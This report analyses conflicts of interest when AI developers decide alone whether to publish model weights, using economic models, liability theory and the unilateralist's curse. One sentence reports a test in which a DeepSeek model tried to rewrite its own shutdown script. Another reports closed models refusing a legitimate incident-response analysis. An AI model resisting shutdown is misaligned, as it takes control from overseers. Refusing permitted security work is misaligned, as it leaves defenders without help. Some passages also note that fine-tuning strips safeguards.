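# Conflicts of interest when AI developers decide alone whether to release their model weights

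## Who decides on releasing model weights, and what a conflict of interest is

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers it learned in training. They determine how the model responds to a user's input, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. A company that trains a model therefore has to choose who gets a copy. Some companies put the weights on the internet for anyone to download, while others keep them on their own servers and sell access to the model. The choice affects the company's income and reputation, as well as people who have no part in the decision, such as researchers who could use the model and people whom criminals might use it to defraud. In most countries the company decides alone, and whether it can be trusted to take those outsiders into account is a question about conflicts of interest.

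### Open models, closed models and the options between

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whatever the licence and whether or not the developer publishes the training data and code. People often call such models "open source", but CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that the term has ten formal criteria in software and that many open-weight models do not meet them. A closed model is one that people can use only through the developer's app or its programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model.

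Developers also have options between publishing the weights and withholding them. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a review by the US agency for telecommunications policy, describes staged release as handing out information and components gradually, so that risks at one stage have time to show before the next. A developer can also give the weights only to vetted researchers, or open the API first and publish the weights later. The Chinese company Moonshot AI opened the API first for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Moonshot also changed the model it planned to publish. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software)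 and deliberately reduced that ability.

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, published a policy on 3 December 2026 that requires a second approval before anyone may download a model already approved for use on DeepSeek's own servers, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

### Why publication is final

The developer of a closed model can watch how customers use it. The developer can also block any of them at any time, as Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues note in *Beyond Release* (2025). Published weights, however, are stored on other people's machines. A hosting site can take the files down, but anyone who already has them can pass them on. The French company Mistral AI published its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls, so a takedown by a hosting site would not have stopped the files from spreading.

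Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) observe in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that a developer who finds a flaw in released weights can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and that a person who wants to exploit the flaw has good reason to keep the old one. Licences do little to prevent misuse. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite the alleged use of Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

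Releasing weights can also weaken a model's safeguards, meaning the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests. A downloaded copy does not include the filters on the developer's servers. The effect of these filters varies, but in one test by the organisation Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's filters on and 40% of the time without them. The copy keeps the refusals built in by training, but fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, can remove them for far less money and computing power than the original training took. Fine-tuning can also add harmful abilities that the developer never tested for. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for another purpose.

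Closed models have weak safeguards too. Users find phrasings that get round the refusals, and some developers sell fine-tuning through their APIs, which can weaken the safeguards further. But developers of closed models, unlike those who release their weights, have a chance to notice misuse and respond.

A company therefore can't undo the mistake of publishing a model's weights, but it can correct the mistake of withholding them by publishing later. A month's delay would deprive the world of a month's benefit and might lose the company some customers.

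### What "alone" means

A company decides alone, in the sense that matters here, when nobody outside it has the power to say no. It may still ask outsiders to test the model, and the law may oblige it to document or report what it has done. (Who has to sign off inside the company is a matter for its own rules.)

At the end of 2026, developers in most places still decide alone whether to release their model weights. In the United States, the White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary government review of the most capable models and expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. The European Union's AI Act and the frontier-model laws of California and New York place duties on developers but do not require them to get government approval before releasing weights.

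It is unclear whether the American review will cover open models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in early August that the framework excluded them, but nine days later PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited reports that the White House was preparing to include them. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, though the administration had not published the framework's text as of mid-October.

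China is the main exception. In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, and days later an account affiliated with state television announced that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the state wants to oversee the transfer of the model itself, and that the proposed controls would not restrict foreign use of a Chinese API. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a commentary in The Straits Times, interprets the proposal as a signal that Beijing can stop the outflow of models, even if it is not doing so now.

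Elsewhere, each company applies its own standard. Özcan and colleagues found no common industry rule for when to publish weights, so one company may do very little testing and then publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

### What people claim for and against open weights

Supporters and critics of releasing weights both start from the fact that anyone can then take the model and do as they like with it. Supporters argue that this lets researchers and small firms build on a large model they could never afford to train. A hospital or bank can run the model on its own machines without sending confidential data to another company. It can also keep the same version for as long as it likes, whereas a model behind an API may change without notice. Outsiders can examine the model for flaws, and a handful of companies have less control over a technology that many people depend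 on.

Critics answer that fraudsters, makers of fake intimate images and hostile states get the model on the same terms as everyone else, and that nobody can see what they do with it. Seger and colleagues worry most about future models that could help someone build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. In a study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an existing open model, GLM 5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, used security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users to create working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

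Both lists are weaker than they look. Anyone can download open weights, but not everyone can run them. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the processors needed to run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B cost at least $200,000, a price that must exclude many academics and criminals, though both can rent machines or use a smaller model. A fraudster who cannot get an open model may also manage well enough with a closed one or a search engine.

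Much of the argument is therefore about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. NTIA adopted this measure so that open models would not be treated more strictly than other systems that pose a similar risk. DeepSeek's new policy applies it by comparing each model considered for release with the strongest current open model and the leading closed ones.

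How much a new open model could add depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Other measures give a wider gap. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October, and *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of eight to ten months on tests with private data and four to six months on tests with public data.

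In 2024, NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. It also warned that there might be no proof that a model is too dangerous to release until such a model has been released. If so, whoever decides on a release must judge the danger beforehand on incomplete evidence, and at present the developer decides.

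### Conflict of interest

The term "conflict of interest" comes from professional ethics. Writing about doctors and medical researchers in 1993, the political theorist Dennis Thompson defined it as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as financial gain, tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare. The philosopher Michael Davis says a person or organisation has a conflict of interest when their relationship with someone requires them to exercise judgement on that party's behalf, and they have an interest that tends to interfere with doing so properly.

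Both definitions describe a situation, and neither requires bad conduct. A surgeon who buys shares in a maker of artificial hips has a conflict of interest from that day on, even if her choice of hips remains impeccable. Thompson defined conflicts this way because outsiders can rarely establish what motivated a professional, and the professional may not know either. The secondary interest is usually legitimate in itself. Surgeons may own shares, but it becomes a problem when the shares influence their medical decisions too much.

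This is harder to apply to an AI company than to a surgeon, because the company has no patient. Its directors answer first to the company, and the people whom a published model might harm are not its clients. Release decisions still seem to involve a conflict of interest, although a strict reader of Davis could say they involve only an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker. Many developers test their models for dangerous abilities, publish rules about what they will do with the results, and ask governments and the public to rely on their findings. In doing so they take on a judgement that others depend on, and where no authority can overrule them, outsiders have no other judgement to rely on. Their primary duty is therefore to judge a release by its effects on everyone it touches. The developer's own gain is the secondary interest, and it can distort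 the judgement towards releasing or withholding a model, since a company can also harm outsiders by keeping back something useful and safe.

### Four motives

The developer's own stake can be commercial, competitive, reputational or ideological. Each kind can favour release or withholding.

Developers that sell access to a model usually have a financial incentive to keep its weights private, because people who can run the model themselves may stop paying for access, as CSET notes. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, shows how that incentive can be different. Three days after unveiling K3 in July 2026, the company stopped taking new subscribers because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights could spread K3 far beyond the machines Moonshot had, as Krywko (2026) points out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

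A company's position among its rivals can also affect whether it releases weights. Seger and colleagues report that some large laboratories restricted access partly out of competitive concern. Releasing weights gives rivals the product of a very expensive training run. A challenger, however, may release weights to attract users. The Straits Times describes how Chinese developers used cheap open models to win over start-ups and research institutions that might otherwise have bought from Silicon Valley.

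Reputational pressure favoured openness in July 2026, when the chip maker Nvidia organised a public letter defending open weights. OpenAI and Google did not sign at first. According to Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, attention turned to their absence, and both signed within days. Signing a letter commits a company to much less than publishing a model does, so this is evidence only of pressure. DeepSeek may be an example of pressure towards caution, since its stricter policy appeared about a week after Concordia AI's findings on the shutdown script. The timing suggests a connection, but the company may well have been drafting the policy for months.

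People admit to ideological motives more readily than to any others. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the benefits of open AI platforms "overwhelming", and many researchers were trained in a tradition that treats open publication as a principle. On the other side, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued in 2026 that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism". Sincere conviction can bias how people read the evidence just as much as financial interest can. The two are also hard to tell apart. Meta was giving its models away at the time of LeCun's comment, and OpenAI sells access to closed models.

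### What kinds of evidence there are

Nobody can directly observe how much weight a company's leaders gave to losses suffered by people outside the company, so the evidence is indirect. Economic theory can predict when a company that follows its own interest will publish too much or too little, but it cannot establish that a particular company did so. The evidence about particular companies comes from their histories, above all OpenAI's handling of its GPT-2 model in 2019 and Meta's decisions from its first LLaMA model in 2023 to its Muse models in 2026. These records show what the companies did and the reasons they gave, but seldom whether those reasons were the real ones.

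Comparing many companies helps somewhat, because if views on openness follow business models across many of them, coincidence is a less likely explanation, though the pattern is still only a correlation. Experiments can isolate cause because the experimenter decides who gets a stake in the outcome, but the existing experiments studied decisions in other fields. Outside retests of developers' safety claims come closest to directly detecting a mistaken judgement, although a mistake may have causes other than a conflict of interest.

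Public backlash, legal liability and companies' internal rules bear on the separate question of whether a developer whose judgement has gone wrong would meet any resistance before it releases the weights.

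## Harms and benefits that fall on others, in theory

A self-interested company considers only its own income and costs when deciding whether to publish a model's weights, but many of the consequences fall on others. A clinic may adapt the model for free, and a fraudster may use it to steal a pensioner's savings. Neither the clinic's benefit nor the pensioner's loss appears in the company's accounts. A simple economic model of these externalities is enough to work out when a self-interested company will wrongly publish or withhold weights.

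### Two ways to get it wrong

The model has four quantities. Each compares publishing the weights with the developer's next-best option, which is usually to sell access through an API.

- *b* is the developer's own gain from publishing. It is negative if the developer loses more in sales than it gains in other ways.
- *e* is the benefit to everyone else.
- *h* is the expected harm to everyone else, meaning the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability.
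- *λ* (the Greek letter lambda) is the share of *h* that the developer ends up paying, for example as compensation to victims.

Let *b* be the developer's benefit from publishing the weights, *e* the benefit to others, *h* the total harm, and *λ* the share of that harm that falls on the developer. A self-interested developer publishes if *b* > *λh*, while society, which includes the developer, gains if *b* + *e* > *h*. When *λh* < *b* < *h* − *e*, the developer publishes although the total harm exceeds the total benefit, so there is too much release. When *h* − *e* < *b* < *λh*, the developer does not publish although society would gain, so there is too little.

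The difference between society's net gain and the developer's is *e* − (1 − *λ*)*h*, the benefit that other people get for free minus the harm for which nobody compensates them. If this difference is negative for a given model, a self-interested developer can err only by publishing it, and if it is positive, only by withholding it.

In the first of two invented examples, a risky model has a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $100 billion, so *h* is $1 billion. In the second, a low-risk model could do only minor damage, but publishing it would cost the developer some sales. In both cases the developer pays 5% of the harm.

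| | Risky model | Low-risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own gain, *b* | $200 million | −$20 million |
| Benefit to others, *e* | $500 million | $500 million |
| Expected harm to others, *h* | $1 billion | $50 million |
| Developer's share of the harm, *λh* | $50 million | $2.5 million |
| Developer's net result, *b* − *λh* | +$150 million | −$22.5 million |
| Everyone else's net result, *e* − (1 − *λ*)*h* | −$450 million | +$452.5 million |
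| Society's net result, *b* + *e* − *h* | −$300 million | +$430 million |

The developer publishes the risky model, which costs society $300 million, and withholds the low-risk one, which would have brought society $430 million.

Making the developer pay for more of the harm solves only one of these problems. If the developer's share of the harm, *λ*, rose above 20%, it would withhold the risky model because its share would exceed its $200 million gain. But it still wouldn't publish the low-risk model, even if *λ* were zero. A developer that pays for all the harm but earns nothing from the benefits to others will also withhold some models that it should publish. For example, if the developer gains $200 million (*b*), others gain $500 million (*e*) and the harm is $300 million (*h*), full liability would stop a release worth $400 million to society.

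Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a fuller version of this model and describes both errors. A company that sells access keeps its subscription income and its data on users whether or not secrecy makes anyone safer, so it may restrict access too much. A company that gains from wide adoption may publish too much, because the harm from misuse falls on third parties. A negative *b* is realistic, at least at first, because Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs.

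### Benefits that the developer cannot collect

The argument that developers publish too little depends on *e*. Few of the benefits cited by supporters of open weights earn the developer money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of people who adapt a model to a minority language. They could not have paid the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to train a leading model, and the company that did pay may never hear of them.

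Commey describes a case from July 2026 in which an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The company's response team wanted to use AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, but the closed models it tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis by running an open model, GLM 5.2, on its own machines. The model's developer would normally earn nothing from such use.

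People who don't use open models may benefit too. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of what companies charge for using language models, found that closed competitors cut their prices measurably after each major open release. This benefit is easy to overcount, because if a closed competitor's customers save $100 million, its owners lose $100 million, and society gains only from the extra use that the lower price encourages.

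The same caution applies to the largest figure available. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimated that users could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching from closed models to open ones that were cheaper and scored better on tests. Much of that money would have come out of closed developers' revenue. Nagle and Yue extrapolated from OpenRouter, a marketplace that handles just under 1% of paid use, and other ways of scaling up gave anything from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. Nor does the estimate include the cost of switching, as Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, points out. (Nagle is also chief economist at the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.)

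The savings people were already making from open models were far smaller, between $350 million and $1.23 billion in total across all of them. By that measure, the $500 million in the worked examples is a lot for a single release. But Nagle and Yue could not observe the use of models that people run on their own computers. They also did not count new knowledge or products built on open models, which they think could be worth more than the savings.

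*Beyond Private or Public* (2025) presents a formal proof that developers restrict access to language models more than is best for society, because restriction raises prices and cuts off benefits to third parties. But restriction also prevents harms to third parties. The proof's formula includes a term for these harms, and the conclusion follows only if they are small enough. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead stresses that when a company releases a model that makes cyberattacks easier, the harm falls mainly on the victims, and the company does not fully account for it when deciding. Whether release does third parties more good or more harm will vary by model, so theory alone cannot establish a general bias towards release or withholding.

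### Why the developer's share of the harm may be small

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) distinguishes accidents that hurt a company's customers from accidents that hurt strangers. Customers who think a product is dangerous will pay less for it or go elsewhere, so the company loses money even if nobody sues. A stranger, such as someone defrauded with the help of the product, has no purchase to withhold. Many of the harms that critics of open weights fear would fall on strangers.

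Publishing the weights probably lowers *λ* further. If a gang uses a model through an API to write thousands of convincing messages that appear to come from a bank, the developer may notice and close the account, and investigators can ask for the records later. The victims can blame the developer if it ignored clear warnings. If the gang has downloaded the weights instead, the only records are on its own machines. Its victims may never learn that it used a model, or which one, and somebody else may have fine-tuned that model before the gang used it. The developer can also truthfully say that it had no way to stop the fraud.

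The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that flaws found in open models can expose flaws in closed ones, so some of the harm may occur through a competitor's product. An API does not guarantee a high *λ*, because criminals can use stolen accounts, but it at least gives investigators a place to start.

Even when a court finds the right company, the company may be unable to pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish this problem from that of the "disappearing defendant", who is never caught. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how inability to pay affects incentives. A person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage will treat the damage as if it were $30,000, because that is all he can lose. In Shavell's corporate example, an electric utility with assets of $100 million is considering a nuclear power plant.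 An accident could cost billions, but the utility can lose only its $100 million, so it may build a plant it should not build and spend too little on safety.

If the risky model causes a $100 billion disaster, a developer worth $2 billion can pay at most $2 billion of the damage. At a 1% chance of disaster, its expected loss is at most $20 million, so *λ* cannot exceed 2% even if the law makes the company liable for everything. A company would need to be worth more than $20 billion before full liability could outweigh the $200 million gain. If the release were certain to cause $1 billion of harm, *h* would be the same, but the $2 billion company could pay all of it. Liability is therefore least effective against the rare catastrophes that most worry critics of open weights.

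Insurance could close the gap, but the company has little reason to buy it. At a fair price, full cover against the disaster would cost $1 billion, and $980 million of that would pay for losses that the company would otherwise never bear. A government could make insurance compulsory, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that this may shut out parties with few assets, which here could mean university groups and start-ups. Insurers will also cover only a limited amount, which Trout puts at about $20 billion for a single company.

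The choice of legal rule also matters, though actual law differs between countries. If a company has to pay only when it was careless, it has a strong reason to test its model properly, because doing so frees it from all liability. Shavell shows that this can work even when the company's assets fall somewhat short of the possible harm. But a careful company pays nothing for harm that happens despite its tests, so the rule doesn't make it count that harm when it decides whether to publish the model at all.

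Trout asked which AI developers could survive an unexpected $20 billion bill. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, with net assets in the hundreds of billions, almost certainly could. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, while OpenAI and Anthropic would have depended on investors putting in more money. These judgements rest on company figures from 2025 or earlier, when the largest start-ups were growing very fast.

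Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence that companies take less care when they cannot pay for the harm they cause. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) treated this as the main problem, but Trout, who works for an AI insurance firm, now considers other distortions, such as the race for market share, at least as important. This view rests partly on intuition, as Trout doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident.

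### The value of waiting

Besides publishing the weights now or never publishing them, the developer can wait and decide later. Waiting can be valuable because publication cannot be undone.

Economists have used land development to study the value of delaying an irreversible decision. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) argued that uncertainty about environmental costs can justify holding back an irreversible project, and Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version. An owner can develop a piece of land now, or leave it alone and decide next period, when the uncertainty will be gone. Let *X* and *Y* be the later payoffs from preserving and developing the land. An owner who waits can pick whichever turns out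 better, and expects E[max(*X*, *Y*)], where E means the average over all the possibilities. An owner who ignores the chance to learn would plan on max(E[*X*], E[*Y*]), which is never larger and is usually smaller. Economists call the difference quasi-option value. It exists even for people who do not mind risk, but the OECD stresses that it requires a real opportunity to learn.

Suppose that publishing some weights would bring $200 million to the developer and $500 million to others. The harm would be $100 million with a probability of 75% and $2.1 billion with a probability of 25%, so the expected harm, *h*, is $600 million. Publishing now would give society an expected gain of $100 million. Suppose also that six months of tests would reveal which harm to expect, but that the delay would reduce the benefits by $100 million. If society waited and published only if the tests showed the smaller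 harm, it would have a 75% chance of gaining $500 million. Its expected gain would then be $375 million, so it should wait.

A developer that cares only about itself should not wait for the test results. With *λ* at 5%, the worse outcome would cost it $105 million. If $30 million of the cost of delay fell on the developer, it would still gain $170 million by publishing, so it would publish whatever the tests showed. The results would therefore be worth nothing to it, and waiting for them would cost it $30 million. A low *λ* thus weakens the developer's reasons both to find out how dangerous its model is and to act on what it learns.

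Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher's argument relies on the assumption that information arrives whether or not anyone acts. A developer can learn a good deal from its own tests and from other companies' models. But if people discover what a model can do only by using it, a developer that waits will learn little. NTIA's warning that evidence of danger may come only after a release suggests that this could happen. In that case it makes more sense to take a small, reversible step, such as opening an API, than to do nothing.

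The developer also has its own flexibility to protect. Publishing the weights permanently ends its chance to be the only seller of access to that model. Fisher shows that the theory of business investment values such flexibility in the same way. A company unsure what its model will earn may therefore wait longer than the public interest requires, and it can give safety as the reason.

### Guesses, and founders who want more than money

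The calculation is simple only because it assumes numbers that are hard to estimate. Publishing the risky model harms society on balance if the chance of disaster is 1%, but benefits it if the chance is below 0.7%, and it is hard to imagine a test that could distinguish the two. Liability cannot correct a bad estimate either. A developer that believed the chance was 0.1% would expect only $100 million of harm, so it would publish for a gain of $200 million even if it had to pay for all the harm. Trout thinks overconfidence is likely in a young industry with many start-ups.

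Commey's results illustrate how much depends on such guesses. Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumed values: closed access, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost no restrictions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of the combinations and closed access in 18.3%. The share for closed access fell to 7.7% when Commey narrowed the ranges of the assumptions and rose to 32.3% when Commey widened them. These percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right.

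One input is how quickly different people would get a comparable model anyway. Commey starts by assuming that this takes well-equipped attackers 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43 years. After one year, such an attacker would have a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute, compared with 50% for a defender, so publication would do more to equip the defender. Petty criminals have few other ways to get a model, and publication could help them most. The rates are only illustrative. Commey lists six unmeasured quantities that a real calculation would need, including these delays and the harm done by people who could attack only with a freely available model. Another developer's release could also suddenly change the answer.

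The assumption that developers care only about their own gain is also doubtful, since Seger and colleagues observe that many AI researchers personally value openness. One way to allow for unselfish motives is to suppose that the developer values each dollar outsiders gain or lose at some fraction of a dollar of its own. With these numbers, a developer that valued outsiders' dollars at 5 cents would no longer withhold the low-risk model needlessly, because outsiders stand to gain so much from it. But it would still release the risky model, despite the harm, unless it valued their dollars at more than 33 cents.

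A founder who loves openness for its own sake, or wants to be famous for it, is harder to fit into this theoretical model. They might publish the risky AI model even at a loss. Counting these satisfactions as part of *b* would make any decision consistent with some value of *b*, so the theoretical model would no longer predict anything.

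## What happens when many developers decide separately

The theory so far covers a single developer. But several companies may have similar models at the same time, and any one of them can publish. Even if they all cared only about the public good, they would release too many harmful models.

### The most optimistic estimate decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes what happens when each of several people can take a step that affects everyone, whatever the others think. Each person estimates the value of the step and acts if the estimate is positive. Some overestimate and some underestimate, but only one has to act, so the step is taken whenever the highest estimate is positive. One of the paper's examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Many people could have brought them in, and in 1859 the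 grazier Thomas Austin did, expecting little harm. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

Suppose that a release is worth *V* to society, and that each developer's estimate is *V* plus a random error. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If *V* is −1, a developer publishes only when its error is greater than 1, which has a probability *p* of about 16%. The chance that at least one of *N* developers publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is 58% for five developers and 82% for ten.

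In practice, developers are unlikely to make independent errors, because they read the same research and run similar tests. The table shows the chance that at least one developer publishes the harmful model when their errors are correlated.

| Number of developers | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 26% |
| 10 | 82% | 54% | 30% |

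If all developers made the same errors, ten would be no more dangerous than one. *N* also counts only companies with a comparable model. By one measure, there were at least three in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and models from DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about equally on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

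The curse can occur without a conflict of interest, so a harmful release is not in itself evidence of one. But a conflict makes it worse. If commercial interest raised every developer's estimate by 0.5, one developer would wrongly release 31% of the time, and at least one of five would do so 84% of the time.

### Remedies and objections

Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies. One is that developers could share their evidence before deciding, although some of it may be dangerous to share and they may still disagree afterwards. Another is that each developer could set a higher threshold for its estimate of the release's value, by asking what it would believe if it were the only one in favour. In a version of the model where good and bad initiatives are equally common, the best threshold rises from zero for a lone decision-maker to 0.54 for two and 1 for four.

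The third remedy is to defer to the law, to a vote or to a single chosen decision-maker. If five developers voted and their errors were independent, a majority would wrongly approve the harmful release only 3% of the time, compared with 11% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. Collective restraint has a precedent. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, and they kept to the agreement until a conference the next year settled on safety guidelines.

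A vote among AI developers would leave out the people a release might harm. It would also leave out any company that had judged such a model too dangerous to build, which could bias the result towards release.

The post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that sensible people would not simply act on their own estimates. If nobody else has published, the others probably had doubts, which is a reason to hold back. In the post's example, 15 people each judge correctly 75% of the time, and someone with a favourable impression should publish only about 15% of the time. By the post's formula, the group would still publish something harmful about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone acted on first impressions. A majority vote would reduce this to about 2%. Bostrom and colleagues had discussed this kind of reasoning but doubted that people could manage it. In response, the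 post cites a study of US federal auctions, where companies faced a similar problem and bid very rationally.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often contain the damage. For example, a researcher who finds a promising drug molecule can safely pass it on despite worries about side effects, because later trials are meant to catch them. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for new technologies, poorly regulated areas and small chances of disaster, and says future AI fits all three. Data on rare disasters is scarce, so estimates of them vary widely. Doubling the spread of the errors in the example would raise the chance that at least one of five developers wrongly releases a model from 58% to 84%.

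A more basic objection is that people who act alone have often done good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, and warns that a principle of conformity would slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might have worked badly in the past. They reply that the successes may be easier to remember than the failures, and that the curse may have helped only because other pressures discouraged independent action too strongly. Developers that profit from keeping their models closed face this kind of pressure not to release them.

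### "Someone else will release it anyway"

A developer can accept all this and still argue that withholding its weights would achieve nothing, because a rival will soon publish an equivalent model. If so, the developer's release causes only the harm that occurs before the rival's release.

The argument that a rival will release an equivalent model anyway is weaker the later and less certain the rival's release is. Suppose that criminals would use a model to do $10 million of damage a month for two years, after which it would be obsolete. If a rival were certain to publish an equivalent in six months, releasing the model now would add $60 million of harm. If there were only a 60% chance of that, and otherwise nobody would publish one, the expected added harm would be $132 million. Commey cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, in which leading open models matched the cyber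 abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Even when a developer is right that a rival will release an equivalent, that release may therefore be months away.

The argument also applies to the benefits. Suppose that, in the earlier example of the risky model, a rival's release would bring about 90% of the effects anyway. The developer's release would then add $100 million of harm instead of $1 billion, and $50 million of benefit to others instead of $500 million. Most of the developer's $200 million would be money that the rival would otherwise have made. Society would still lose $30 million, down from $300 million, while the developer would keep nearly all of its gain.

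A rival's model can turn a bad release into a good one only if it replaces the harms more fully than the benefits. Commey's starting assumptions suggest that it does, because well-equipped attackers find substitutes sooner than defenders do. But Commey also gives an example in which defenders find them sooner, and a release adds 3.7 times as much to the attackers' expected capability after a year.

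A rival's model may also be too large to replace the one in question. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 specialised processors, whereas the smaller version of gpt-oss needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. A petty criminal could run the smaller gpt-oss at home but probably not Kimi K3.

Predictions about rivals can also be self-fulfilling. If two developers each publish their weights because they expect the other to, both turn out to be right, even though neither would have published if each had expected the other not to. A developer that stands to gain from publishing has a motive to believe its rival will publish, and it usually can't check what the rival intends.

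### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Marginal-risk analysis is a more careful form of the same argument. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for it. The analyst describes a specific threat, such as a type of fraud, and works out how serious it already is without open models and what defences exist. The analyst then looks for evidence of what open models add, considers how easily new defences could deal with the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties. Many academics co-wrote the paper, as did employees of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, which had an interest in open models.

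They applied the steps to two threats and reached different conclusions. Open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the models too. They added considerable risk for fake intimate images, because people with no expertise could use a specially trained open model to make sexual images of a particular person, with software that could run on a phone. The first conclusion may be out of date, since GLM 5.3 has now produced working exploits for Firefox, but the steps can be applied again as models and defences change.

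The method is sound when the alternative being compared is available to the same people, does the same job and will exist whatever the developer decides. A closed model that blocks suspicious customers is a poor baseline for one that anybody can download and alter. Evidence is also often missing. Kapoor and colleagues found that six of seven earlier studies of misuse had not completed all the steps, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools and models.

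Kapoor and colleagues do not offer the method as a complete rule for release. It does not weigh benefits against risks, cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of, and does not make developers coordinate. Coordination matters when each developer uses the others' latest models as its baseline.

Suppose open models cause $100 million of harm a year, and every developer follows a rule never to publish a model that would raise the total by more than 10%. Each month, one new model raises the harm by exactly 10%. After a year the harm has risen to $314 million a year, and after two years to $985 million. Every developer has kept to the rule and can truthfully describe its contribution as small. Closed models can also raise the baseline if open developers compare their models with closed ones, as DeepSeek does in its policy.

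The *International AI Safety Report* calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends first setting a level of risk that society will tolerate. In the example, a limit of $150 million would rule out the fifth release. But a fixed limit works only if it binds every developer. A developer that held back the fifth release while its rivals continued would give up its own gain and prevent very little harm.

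### Why a developer may race

A developer may also publish early although it would prefer everyone to wait. Suppose two developers would each earn $100 million if both spent six more months on safety tests. If one published now and the other waited, the first would earn $130 million and the second $10 million. If both published now, each would earn $40 million. Each developer would earn more by publishing now, whatever the other did, so both would publish and each would earn $60 million less than if both had waited.

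The solution depends on the numbers. If publishing first earned only $90 million against a rival that waited, a developer that trusted its rival would wait too. Credible information about the rival's plans might then be enough to get both to wait, whereas in the first case they would need an enforceable agreement. Secrecy makes either solution harder. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical study of competition between AI companies, assumes that companies see a rival's progress only after a delay.

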